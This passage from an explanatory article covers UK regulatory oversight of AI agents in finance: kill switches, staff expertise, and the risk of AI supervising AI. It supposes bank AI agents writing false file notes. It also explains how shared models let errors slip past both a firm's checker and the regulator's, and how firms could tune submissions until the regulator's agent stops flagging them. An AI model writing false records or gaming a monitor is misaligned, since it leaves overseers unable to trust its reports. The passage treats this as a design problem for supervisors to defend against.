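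Existing trading halts stop all orders, from people and programs alike. A switch aimed at AI would need labels that identify orders from agents, and preferably the model behind them. It might also make matters worse, because the agents it stopped could include most of the buyers. The FSB's draft describes a gentler version for individual firms, which gradually transfers control from the agent to people. That works only if the firm still has enough capable staff, and the FSB lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI.

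Breeden also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during a crisis. Ukraine has prepared for this since 2022 through "Power Banking", a network of branches meant to serve customers during blackouts. A British equivalent would not help regulators detect a faulty agent, but they would be more willing to switch one off if customers could still reach their money.

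### Experts and shared blind spots

All of these tools need people who understand both finance and AI, and regulators compete for them with companies that pay far more. Regulators could share this expertise. AISI can test a model once for several authorities, and Mills proposes partnerships to bring outside specialists into the AI Lab. AI can also help existing staff search more data. But raising an alarm about a new kind of failure takes judgement and a willingness to doubt the obvious explanation, and Northern Rock's supervisors lacked that willingness despite having plenty of information.

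Using AI to supervise AI creates another problem if regulators and firms depend on the same few models. Suppose AI agents at several banks write 1,000 false file notes, each bank's checking agent misses 10% of its bank's false notes, and the FCA's agent also misses 10%. About 10 false notes get past both checks if the checkers' mistakes are independent, but 100 do if the checkers run on the same model and miss the same notes. Firms might also adjust their submissions until the FCA's agent stopped flagging them, without improving the conduct behind them.

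The FCA can reduce the overlap by using models that differ from those used by the firms it supervises, changing its tests and keeping some of them secret. The FSB's draft says that comparing two models' results helps most when the models use different data or methods. Many useful checks don't need AI. The comparison of 50 insurers, for example, requires only arithmetic and correct records.

Supervisors can also check some of those records by calling, say, 20 randomly chosen customers, asking what the agent told them and comparing the answers with the firm's price list. The calls would be slow and would reliably catch only failures that affect at least one customer in seven, but the firm's AI would have no part in producing the evidence.
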